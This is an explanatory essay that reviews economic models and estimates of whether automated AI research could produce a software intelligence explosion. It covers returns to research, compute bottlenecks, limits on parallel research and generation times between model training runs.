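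Anson Ho of Epoch AI and the economist Parker Whitfill later made new estimates of *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central values lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues report the 90% ranges as 0.7 to 2.1 for computer vision, 0.4 to 2.7 for reinforcement learning and 1.1 to 3.2 for language models. Only the range for language models is entirely above 1, and its lower end is close to 1.

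Chan and colleagues, who include Eth and Davidson, used these results to calculate how quickly progress might speed up. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. Each doubling then takes about 76% as long as the last, and the pace of progress rises tenfold after eight or nine doublings. Starting from a recent doubling time of 4.5 months, the tenfold rise would take about 17 months. At that point, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The calculation assumes that *r* stays the same and that nothing else slows the loop. It also leaves out any sudden jump when automation arrives, which would shorten the 17 months.

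A λ of 1.40 is hard to believe. It means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, but λ is supposed to represent the waste from duplicated effort, so it should be no higher than 1. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that they have too little data to estimate λ and β separately, and hope that the ratio is more reliable. But the 17-month figure depends on the separate values. If λ were 0.75 and *r* stayed the same, the tenfold increase would take about two and a half years.

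The ratio also has problems. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting published papers, but a count of one field's papers leaves out ideas from other fields. Modern language models, for example, rely on "residual connections" (shortcuts between the layers of a network), which owe much to work on computer vision. To measure efficiency, they had only an average growth rate for each field, so they had to assume that software had improved at a constant pace.

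To avoid counting papers, Forethought also estimated *r* from OpenAI's staff numbers and spending on computing power from 2022 to 2025. The growth rates it used imply an *r* of just under 1. This measure leaves out academic research that OpenAI benefits from. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI has, so including it would raise *r*.

Estimates of *r* also depend on how improvement is measured. Existing estimates for AI use training efficiency, the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard. But the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the computing power needed to run each one. Making models more capable could be worth more than improving either, because, as Chan and colleagues point out, even a vast number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius.

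### How much progress would fit into a year

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, August 2025) extends the model to include how much faster research becomes when automation arrives and how far the software can improve before it reaches its limits. Neither can be calculated from *r* alone, even if *r* is reliable. The scenario begins when a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times as much research labour. Computing power stays fixed, and the company never pauses to check what its systems are doing.

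The three main inputs are the initial speed-up, *r*, and the distance to the limits of software. Davidson and Houlden estimate that the initial speed-up would be between 2 and 32 times the recent pace of software progress, with a median of 8. They base this partly on a survey of five researchers. The researchers gave answers from 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5, when asked directly how much faster AI progress would become. The mean rose to 14 when they estimated the separate sources of the speed-up, such as fewer bugs and more use of small experiments. Davidson and Houlden double both figures because they attribute only half of past AI progress to software. A simple economic model gave them 15. They chose the lower median of 8 partly because less capable AI systems would already have made many of the easy improvements.

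They chose a range for *r* from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They reached the median by adjusting Epoch AI's figure for computer vision five times:

| Adjustment | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting value for computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Improvements after pretraining count as well | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
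| Researchers can no longer find easy gains at new scales of hardware | 1.7 |
| Ideas become harder to find by about 2030 | 1.2 |

Each adjustment has a reason, but the sizes of several are guesses, and the final value is so close to 1 that one different guess could reverse the conclusion. The reduction from 4 to 3 is especially open to dispute. Davidson and Houlden kept it small because the most valuable experiments are about as large as the biggest training runs, and companies have never been able to afford many of those. Ho and Whitfill consider a simple model in which computing power supplies two thirds of the input to research, roughly its share of OpenAI's research budget. In that model, holding computing power fixed cuts *r* to a third of its value. If Davidson and Houlden had used that cut and kept their other adjustments, their median would have been about 0.5. Whitfill and Wu's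 test of whether computing power would stop the loop is directly relevant to this disagreement.

The distance to the limits of software is the most speculative input. Davidson and Houlden suppose that training the first fully automated researcher takes 10<sup>28</sup> calculations, about 10,000 times their estimate of what a human brain performs in a lifetime of learning. Matching the brain would therefore make training about 10,000 times as efficient, though they allow for anything from a hundred to a million times. They expect further gains beyond the brain, because people spend little of their lives studying AI and because biology restricts how neurons can learn. In total, they allow for 6 to 16 tenfold improvements. In the model, *r* falls steadily as the software improves and reaches zero at the limit, so even an accelerating loop eventually slows down.

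Davidson and Houlden then ran simulations with randomly chosen values for these inputs and for the loss from duplicated effort. More than three years of AI progress took place in less than one year in about 60% of the simulations, and more than ten years did in about 20%. The figures for periods of four months or less were about 40% and 10%. A year of progress here includes the gains that would normally come from additional chips, so three years of it requires six years of software progress at the recent pace.

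The one-year odds depend heavily on the guess about the initial speed-up. If software progress became more than six times as fast and stayed at that pace, three years of AI progress would fit into one year. Under Davidson and Houlden's assumptions, the chance of an initial speed-up that large is 60%. The chance of a speed-up above 20 times, enough for ten years of progress, is about 17%. Over a full year, the simulations in which the loop accelerates seem to roughly balance those in which it fades or reaches its limits.

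The loop matters more over four months. Without it, three years of progress in that time would require a constant speed-up of 18, which has only about a 21% chance, and ten years would require a speed-up far beyond the assumed range. The simulated odds, 40% and 10% respectively, therefore depend heavily on self-acceleration. This result is more worrying for overseers because four months leaves little time to evaluate a system, agree on a response and carry it out.

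Davidson and Houlden also tested changes to the model. Shortening training runs as progress speeds up uses some of the efficiency gains, but barely affects the odds. Ord, who models how the time between generations limits a takeoff, treats that delay differently. If AI gradually speeds up research in the years before full automation, the chance of fitting ten years of progress into one rises to 32%, partly because this version starts with a higher *r* and more room for improvement. Davidson and Houlden call the exercise a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers.

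### Efficiency gains that depend on scale

All these estimates assume that past efficiency gains came from research, but some of the gains may have come from running the same few ideas on more and more chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by removing improvements from language models and measuring how much more computing power the models then needed to reach the same performance.

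An earlier analysis found that language models became 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a hundredfold gain in small models, even after adding published estimates for improvements they had not tested. Most individual changes saved less than half the computing power. One set of changes should have given a gain of about 22 times if their separate effects multiplied, but together they gave only 8 times.

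They then compared two designs at different sizes. The older one, the LSTM, reads text one piece at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read. The transformer, introduced in 2017 and the basis of today's language models, can compare all the pieces with one another at once. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. If the trend held up to the training budgets of 2023, the LSTM would need about 350 times as much as an early transformer.

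Gundlach and colleagues found a smaller effect of the same kind from a change in how developers divide computing power between larger models and more training text. They estimate that the two changes account for 88% of the efficiency gains up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. A company with a fixed training budget would have benefited much less from either change.

A constant advantage can look like continuing progress. Suppose a company adopts a design that is always twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, and trains larger models with it every year. Its efficiency relative to the transformer doesn't improve after the first year, but it appears to improve by about 63% a year relative to the LSTM, because the gap between the LSTM and the transformer widens as the models grow. An estimate of *r* based on the LSTM comparison would credit researchers with gains that came from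 using more chips.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* works out what this means for a fixed amount of computing power. On an earlier version of the figures, training efficiency doubled about every 7 months between 2017 and 2025 with the actual growth in training budgets, but only about every 13 months at a fixed, fairly small budget. If the number of researchers grew at the same rate in both cases, this nearly halves *r*, which would bring most of Ho and Whitfill's central range below 1. Davidson and Houlden had already cut *r* by almost as much, from 3 to 1.7, so their median does not need to be halved again. But most of the progress at the fixed budget came from the transformer alone. Without it, the doubling time would be far longer, and a takeoff might not produce another invention as important.

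The finding does not rule out a software intelligence explosion. If larger computers make new kinds of algorithms worth using, automated researchers with far more chips than today's laboratories have might find many that nobody has had reason to try. Past rates of discovery would then be a poor guide to future rates, which could be higher or lower.

The experiments were also small. The largest model that Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, while frontier models have many billions, so the 350-fold gap depends on a long extrapolation. They also did not test better training data or reinforcement learning, which has produced much of the recent progress. According to Epoch AI, most software progress may come from better data, and relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change estimates of how fast software improves by nearly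 a factor of ten.

### Limits to parallel research

Jones's model also has no ceiling on how fast research can go. Doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, so enough of them could achieve any improvement in ten minutes. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that this cannot be right, because some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones and the steps of a training run must happen in order. Large teams also have to divide up the work without repeating it, and then combine what they find.

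In the past, the number of researchers grew slowly enough for improvements in tools and organisation to keep up, so historical data provide little evidence about this limit. A company that suddenly had millions of AI researchers might reach it immediately. Trammell expects such researchers to be easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with identical knowledge and share their records instantly. But they would also start with the same biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

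An *r* above 1 is therefore necessary but not sufficient for an explosion in Trammell's model. The outcome also depends on how quickly technology improves people's and machines' ability to use many researchers at the same time. If this ability grows as fast as the research workforce, the loop accelerates as Eth and Davidson describe. If it grows more slowly than the workforce but faster than technology in general, the loop still accelerates, but later. If it grows even more slowly, automation may raise the growth rate once but not indefinitely. Nobody has measured which of these cases applies to AI research.

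Davidson and Houlden's model penalises parallel work but puts no ceiling on the gains from adding researchers. In their economic calculation, for example, 30 times as many researchers make progress 2.8 times as fast. Trammell's objection therefore applies most strongly to their fastest simulations, in which the workforce grows far beyond anything in the historical data. It is weaker against a moderate initial speed-up, particularly as some of the 900-fold increase in labour comes from faster thinking rather than more researchers.

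### Experiments that could narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill think economists have already learned most of what they can from historical records, so they propose experiments instead. A laboratory could give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and compare the improvements they find, to measure how strongly computing power limits discovery. Random assignment matters because the researchers with the largest budgets today may also be the most talented. If researchers with small budgets did almost as well as those with large ones, a fixed stock of chips would be less of an obstacle to AI research accelerating itself.

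They also suggest testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs keep their advantage in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues have done this at small scales, but the most important results would come from runs thousands of times larger. If small runs reliably predicted large ones, automated researchers could test far more ideas with the same chips. A third set of experiments would train models with different combinations of old and new algorithms and data to measure how much each contributes. If better data explained most past progress, Ho and Whitfill would consider an explosion less likely, although AI systems can also improve data by filtering it or writing new practice problems.

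Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same task for the same length of time, such as speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers already compete to train quickly. The experiment would show how large a group can get before its agents start repeating each other's work, and whether better coordination tools raise that limit. Historical data mix the efficiency lost by working in parallel with the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and fixing the time separates the two. Researchers outside the big companies could run the experiment because it doesn't require training at frontier scale.

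Other evidence already exists but is private. In July 2026, two METR researchers and seven other economists published *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a series of simple models that METR (2026) hopes will help it forecast AI capabilities. Chan and colleagues write that outsiders would need to know how companies divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research to estimate *r* properly. They want governments to consider making companies report these figures.

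Eth and Davidson suggested that companies regularly measure their software progress and show the results to trusted outsiders. They also proposed that companies commit in advance not to exceed a certain pace, perhaps five times the recent one, without specific safeguards in place. Companies could follow such a limit without knowing *r*, but they would need measurements that can detect a fivefold acceleration within weeks.

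## Whitfill and Wu's test of whether computing power would stop the loop

In Forethought's basic equation, each gain in software efficiency leads to more AI researchers, and more researchers make progress faster. But AI researchers have to train models to test an idea for a better training method, and training needs chips. If a company's chips are already busy, a million extra researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results.

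Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far thought can replace experiments. More researchers might design better tests, discard bad ideas earlier and learn more from small runs. But if most ideas need a test that uses a lot of computing power, however much thought goes into them, a shortage of chips would stop the loop.

### Substitutes and complements

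Whitfill and Wu describe research with a standard economic formula, the production function with constant elasticity of substitution:

*F* = [γ*K*<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup> + (1−γ)*L*<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup>]<sup>σ/(σ−1)</sup>

Here *F* is research effort, *K* is the computing power available for experiments, *L* is research labour (human or AI) and γ is the weight given to computing power. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily a company can replace one input with the other. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to chips, a company that minimises its costs raises its ratio of chips to researchers by σ%. The two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. When σ is 1, the formula becomes *F* = *K*<sup>γ</sup>*L*<sup>1−γ</sup>.

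Suppose both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight, so research effort is also 1. The table shows research effort after labour grows while the stock of chips stays the same.

| Elasticity σ | Labour × 2 | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Labour × 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (substitutes) | 1.46 | 4.3 | 30 | 250,000 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.33 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.00 |

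With σ at 0.5, adding researchers can at most double research effort. The ceiling rises steeply as σ approaches 1, to 16 times the starting level at 0.8 and 512 times at 0.9. Complementarity therefore rules out endless acceleration from labour alone but could still allow a large one-time increase in speed.

Whitfill and Wu put this formula into the same kind of growth equation that Forethought uses. If σ is above 1, the loop accelerates whenever *r*, the returns to research effort, is above 1. If σ is exactly 1, *r* must exceed 1/(1−γ), which is 3 if γ, the weight of computing power, is two thirds. If σ is below 1, the loop accelerates only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case, even a fixed team of human researchers would produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

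### Evidence from four companies

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. They compared the computing power each company used per employee with the cost of an employee relative to that of computing. Computing became far cheaper relative to staff over the period, and the companies used far more of it per person. The size of this response gives a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. With this σ, a hundredfold increase in labour in the example above would raise research effort about 35-fold.

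This baseline version assumes that a calculation was as useful for research in 2024 as in 2014. But experiments may have to grow with the models they are meant to improve, since a method that works in a small model can fail in one thousands of times larger. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate, replacing *K* with the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest training runs. If research computing and training runs both grow tenfold, this number does not change. The estimate of σ falls to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model does not allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

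The answer reverses because the price of computing fell while the price of a frontier-scale experiment rose. In the baseline version, companies spent a growing share of their budgets on computing as it got cheaper, which is what buyers do when one input can substitute for another. But training runs grew faster than computing got cheaper, so each frontier-scale experiment became more expensive, even relative to wages. Measured by experiments, companies spent a growing share on an input whose price was rising, which suggests that they could not easily do without it.

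Neither estimate is reliable, mainly because Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing. They took a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This could distort both results if the true ratio varied, though not if it was constant at some other value. The frontier-scale estimate is affected most, because a constant ratio implies that every company could run the same number of frontier-scale experiments every year. That estimate therefore depends on how staff numbers changed with prices and training runs, not on evidence of how many experiments companies ran. Whitfill and Wu warn that it could be "badly wrong".

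The baseline result is also less certain than its standard error suggests. When Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices differently, σ fell to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, but a σ below 1 means the inputs are complements, and this estimate is too close to 1 to show whether they are complements or substitutes. The frontier-scale estimate stayed close to zero or below it in all their checks.

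### Smaller and cheaper experiments

Chan and colleagues suggest several ways around a shortage of chips. AI researchers could extrapolate better from small experiments or write software that runs each experiment more efficiently. They could also use methods that need less computing power, or find improvements that need no experiments.

In Whitfill and Wu's model, a company that can learn from runs a thousandth of the frontier size gets a thousand times as many useful experiments from its chips. But a fixed advantage does not affect whether the loop accelerates, so AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small runs to large ones. To get another hundredfold increase from the same chips, they would need equally informative runs that were a hundred times smaller. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments show how extrapolation could go wrong. The transformer's advantage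 over the LSTM grew with scale, so researchers who tested only small models would have underrated the transformer.

Making experiments more efficient has a similar limit. If better software makes training ten times as efficient, a company can run ten times as many experiments at the old frontier. It can also train a final model that would previously have needed ten times the computing power. If experiments have to scale up with that model, the company can run no more of them than before. It could keep its final models at the old scale and use the saved computing power for experiments, but it would then give up some of the progress the experiments were meant to produce.

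A shortage of chips can also limit training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an extreme case in which capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. With *T* at 100, improving *A* from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but improving *A* further adds nothing until the company gets more chips.

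Past progress may look like this because companies expected more chips every year and looked for methods suited to larger numbers of chips. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have reason to look for methods that work well in small runs, as academic laboratories already do. Nobody knows how many such methods are left to find.

### Feedback through chip research

The stock of chips can grow. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. Better AI helps engineers design better chips, better chips run more AI researchers, and higher output pays for more of both. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation with full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere,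 the model reaches a singularity, where output becomes infinite, within six years.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues explain the results for general readers in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. Automating 13% of tasks in every sector, including research, with AI would be enough for explosive growth. Hardware research matters most because its returns have historically diminished much less than those in other sectors. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much towards explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods. Close to the threshold, however, the explosion could take many decades.

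The 13% figure assumes a σ of 1 between the tasks AI does and those people do, so the human tasks never become a hard limit. The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti expect the human tasks to be weak links, so that each further increase in the number of AI workers adds less and the extra growth trails off. Davidson and colleagues agree that these bottlenecks are important, but find that AI can still produce explosive growth if it takes over new tasks fast enough.

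Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies this idea to AI research with a fixed stock of chips. He separates AI's efficiency (how much research it gets out of each chip) from its capability (the share of research tasks it can do). The tasks left to people set a ceiling on research that even unlimited AI labour cannot exceed. With a σ of 0.61 between tasks, halving the share of those tasks raises the ceiling almost sixfold.

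An explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough, with returns above 1. Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, though both 95% ranges extend well below 1. An explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations. His model includes the chips that run AI researchers but leaves out the chips needed for experiments, and a shortage of chips for experiments would lower the 49%.

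AI can remove a bottleneck in human labor by learning to do the work, but software cannot remove a shortage of chips so directly. Either experiments have to become smaller or manufacturers have to make more chips. A takeoff that depended on new chip factories would be slower, and it would also be easier to notice because a company can hide a better algorithm much more easily than a factory.

### How strong the loop is now

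Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 estimates of σ inconclusive. They try to measure the loop without knowing exactly how labour and chips combine, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score based on many benchmarks. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. They also estimate that software efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, which implies returns to research of 1. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points would have to double research effort, an increase of roughly 15% per point.

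To see how close AI is to this threshold, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. If AI had no effect on output when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released, the fourfold increase that Anthropic's staff reported equals about 9% per point. At 15% per point, research would have become about nine times as productive over the same 16 points.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining, though the gain per point has been rising. The fourfold figure is probably too high, and it describes people's work. Research effort also depends on chips, so the true gain in research effort is smaller still. But an average over more than a year can hide a recent increase.

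The threshold is also very uncertain. It is based on software efficiency tripling each year, but Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates ranging from 1.5 times a year for small-scale pretraining to 10 times for all methods together. If efficiency grew tenfold a year and the other figures stayed the same, the threshold would fall to between 7% and 8%, and the loop would already be self-sustaining. At 1.5 times a year, it would be above 40%.

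Acceleration could also be temporary. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that process free, training still costs half as much as before. Some parts of the software also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses chips at 50% of their maximum efficiency can get at most twice as fast.

Cunningham and colleagues think that, at least in the near term, AI progress is more likely to accelerate in tasks that can be checked quickly and automatically, such as programming and mathematics, than in AI's abilities as a whole. This could make AI much better at improving AI before it had much effect on the economy.

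### What laboratory spending could reveal

A company that minimises its costs spends more on the inputs that contribute more to its research, so its budget can be used to infer how much it values each input. Cunningham and colleagues ask for the same breakdown of research spending as Chan and colleagues, and also ask how fast each category is growing. They found almost no public data on how much companies spend on running AI researchers.

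The share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers could be decisive. Older estimates imply that one extra point on the capabilities index is worth about as much as running 16% to 35% more copies of an AI researcher. Multiplying that benefit by the share gives the increase in total research effort. For the increase to reach 15% per point, the share would have to be at least about half, and at the lower estimate even the whole budget would barely be enough.

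OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. A share that grows 100-fold must have started at 1% or less, so it could have ended anywhere from tiny to very large.

The size of each experiment matters as much as the total computing power that experiments use. Epoch AI estimated that final training runs used 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and experiments used the other 90%. If every experiment had been as large as a final run, OpenAI could have run about nine for each final run. At a thousandth of that size, it could have run about 9,000. Companies could report the size of the tests that led them to adopt each improvement. If those tests kept shrinking relative to final runs, a shortage of chips would be less likely to stop the loop. If they grew in proportion to final runs,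 Whitfill and Wu's frontier-scale estimate would be more believable.

Cunningham and colleagues also favour a randomised experiment like the one Ho and Whitfill proposed, but with labour varied as well as computing power. As a cheap alternative, they suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power or both. The answers might not help much, because few managers could judge the difference that σ makes at that scale. In the table above, doubling labour raises research effort by 46% when σ is 2 and by 33% when it is 0.5. A hundred times the labour raises it 30-fold when σ is 2 and twofold when it is 0.5. A company can't hire that many people for an experiment, but it could give one team a hundred times as many AI agents as another and both teams the same number of chips for experiments.

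### Growth in computing capacity

The stock of AI chips is still growing quickly. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Growth had been about sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 chips after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth may be slowing further, but the signs are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Other suppliers are expanding too. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s.

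At this rate, quarterly additions would grow almost fourfold in 17 months, the time AI progress takes to become ten times as fast in Chan and colleagues' calculation. Research could therefore keep speeding up as new chips arrive, even if labour and experiments are strong complements, though much more slowly than in a software intelligence explosion. Outsiders can follow this growth through chip sales, but they cannot see how a company uses its chips. A company could give its AI researchers far more computing power within days by reassigning chips that serve its customers.

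## Ord's model of how the time between generations limits a takeoff

A better training method makes a company's AI systems better only after the company has trained one with it, which can take months. Most estimates of a software intelligence explosion use growth equations that leave out this wait, so each gain in efficiency immediately speeds up the search for the next one. Chan and colleagues used such an equation to calculate that AI progress could become ten times as fast in about 17 months. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* that, on the same assumptions, software efficiency becomes infinite after 19 months. Efficiency would have to double infinitely many times in the last two months, less time than it now takes to train one frontier model.

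Chan and colleagues treat this prediction of infinite progress as the point where the equation breaks down. Ord asked whether the infinity comes from the loop itself or from using a smooth equation for a loop that moves in steps. He calls it a singularity when capability passes every finite level before some fixed date. The smooth equation gives a singularity whenever *r*, the returns to research effort, stays above 1, but in a loop that moves in steps, it also depends on the generation time, or how long each trip around the loop takes.

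### Fixed and shrinking steps

When a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker, the howl also builds up in steps. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume jumps about ten times a second. A smooth equation describes this well enough because the steps are short. The steps in AI research can last months, and Ord shows that this difference in length matters.

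Let *T*<sub>*n*</sub> be the length of the *n*th round of improvement and Δ*A*<sub>*n*</sub> the capability that a round adds. If every round takes three months, only 16 rounds fit into four years. Each adds a finite amount, so capability after four years is finite, however fast the gains grow. The same is true of any other date. A singularity requires infinitely many rounds before a fixed date, so the rounds must shrink towards zero fast enough for their total length to be finite. Ord's theorem states the two conditions:

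*A*(*t*) has a singularity if and only if Σ*T*<sub>*n*</sub> is finite and Σ Δ*A*<sub>*n*</sub> is infinite.

A singularity requires the generation times to add up to a finite number and the gains to add up to infinity. Meeting one condition easily does not make up for failing the other. Suppose the *n*th round takes 1/*n* years. The total of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows slowly but without limit, so there is no singularity even if each round multiplies capability by an astronomical number. If the *n*th round takes 1/*n*<sup>1.01</sup> years instead, the total is about 101 years, and a singularity arrives at that point even if the *n*th round adds only 1/*n* to capability.

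Ord's example of a loop that meets both conditions simplifies a model by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. In Ord's version, AI researchers do all the work of speeding up the computers they run on. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes half a year, and the speed becomes infinite after four years. Solomonoff's original model, in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), used a smooth equation in which a fixed yearly budget bought more and more artificial computer scientists. Computing costs halved every four years at first, then faster as the artificial scientists enlarged the research community. With a yearly budget that would at first buy a tenth of the human research community's capacity, the equation reached infinity in about 11 years. Solomonoff warned that such infinities usually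 show that an equation is no longer valid, but he still thought research capacity was very likely to grow a hundredfold over those years.

In a different loop, every round lasts three months and squares the system's capability, which starts at 2. The table compares this loop with Ord's version of Solomonoff's example, where every round doubles capability.

| Round | Shrinking steps: length | Gain | Doubling time | Fixed steps: length | Gain | Doubling time |
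|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | ×2 | 2 years | 3 months | ×2 | 91 days |
| 2 | 1 year | ×2 | 1 year | 3 months | ×4 | 46 days |
| 3 | 6 months | ×2 | 6 months | 3 months | ×16 | 23 days |
| 4 | 3 months | ×2 | 3 months | 3 months | ×256 | 11 days |

The doubling time is the length of a round divided by the number of doublings in it. It halves from each round to the next in both loops, but only the loop whose rounds get shorter is heading for a singularity. A chart of doubling times would wrongly suggest that both are. In the other loop, each round still takes three months but contains twice as many doublings as the last. Its capability after four years is a finite number with almost 20,000 digits.

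### Growth without a singularity

Growth can therefore be faster than any exponential and never reach infinity. Even smooth equations allow this, though only in a narrow range. The roboticist Hans Moravec came across this range in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), where computers produce the knowledge that makes computers faster. If computing power grew in proportion to knowledge, progress was exponential, but if it grew with the square of knowledge, there was, to his surprise, a singularity. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), he found an equation between these two cases. Its solution starts at 1 and reaches about 6 after one unit of time, 600 after two and 190 million after three, whereas ordinary exponential growth would reach about 3, 7 and 20.

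With fixed steps, this kind of growth is no longer unusual, because it occurs whenever the gain per round grows more than proportionally with capability. Li and colleagues proved a similar result for smooth growth with a fixed delay before each improvement takes effect. With such a delay, no value of *r* produces a singularity. If *r* is above 1, the total number of doublings eventually grows by a factor of about *r* during each delay. With the *r* of 1.39 implied by Chan and colleagues' figures and a three-month delay, that total would rise almost fourfold a year.

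Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero, though this is a judgement about engineering that the theorem doesn't prove. He considers it plausible that AI would first shorten the generation time, which speeds up growth, and that progress would then become a very fast exponential once generations could get no shorter. Capability would later level off as it approached some ceiling.

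A minimum generation time offers little protection if it is short. Suppose the rounds in Solomonoff's example can never be shorter than a week. They reach that length after almost four years, and capability then doubles every week, growing by a factor of more than four quadrillion over the next year. Ord gives a much milder example, in which AI makes research ten times as fast and a decade of progress arrives every year without any change in the shape of the curve. In a July 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, he said that he found an intelligence explosion credible but that it probably wouldn't happen, and that he thought the speed-up could be dangerous without one.

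These equations also usually describe growth in efficiency, not intelligence. Infinite efficiency would give a company unlimited AI labour of the kind it already had. Ord doubts that this would be enough for tasks where nobody can score the results automatically. But such a model leaves out any work on making the successors more intelligent.

Some measures of capability can even become infinite without a dramatic change in the system. For example, a system that stops making mistakes has an infinite average time between them, though its success rate has only risen to 100%. Ord argues that METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, behaves somewhat like this. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in METR's tests, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

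### How long each loop takes

The loops that could drive a takeoff differ greatly in length. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) compares several of them. Ord adds the shortest, changes to the "scaffold", the software that gives a model its tools and instructions.

| What AI improves | Time for one round |
|---|---|
| Number of chip factories | Years |
| Chip designs | Weeks to start production, about a year to match the existing stock of chips |
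| Pretraining | About three months for the training run |
| Further training of an existing model | Much less than pretraining |
| Scaffold | As little as seconds |

Pretraining runs have been getting longer. In July 2025, Epoch AI estimated from 38 large language models that the length of frontier training runs had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expected the growth to stop around 2027, at about nine months, because a company planning a longer run would do better to start later with better chips and algorithms. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) had put the limit at 14 to 15 months.

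This limit could loosen in a takeoff, because the best length for a training run gets shorter as progress speeds up. If the computation a company can effectively buy grows at a continuous rate *g*, the best length for a run that must end on a given date is 1/*g*. Epoch AI assumed that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and that chips give 1.35 times as much computation for the same price. Together these make *g* about 1.4 a year and the best length 8.6 months, which matches Epoch AI's figure. If algorithms improved ten times as fast, the best length would fall to about a month. The past growth in training time is therefore weak evidence that runs would stay long once AI research accelerated.

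Companies can also use efficiency gains to train models faster. If training becomes twice as efficient, a company can train an equally capable model in half the time, provided it can spread the work over enough chips. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated that, without retraining, software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining, the estimate rises to six, because one doubling is used to shorten training runs.

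The delay was larger in a simulation where AI takes over research suddenly and training runs are still long. Software reached infinity in 5 months without retraining, in 10 months if the first run took 30 days, and in 16 months if it took 100 days. It still reached infinity because the simulation treated retraining as continuous, with no minimum length. By Ord's theorem, any fixed minimum would prevent the singularity, though progress could remain very fast until the minimum began to limit it.

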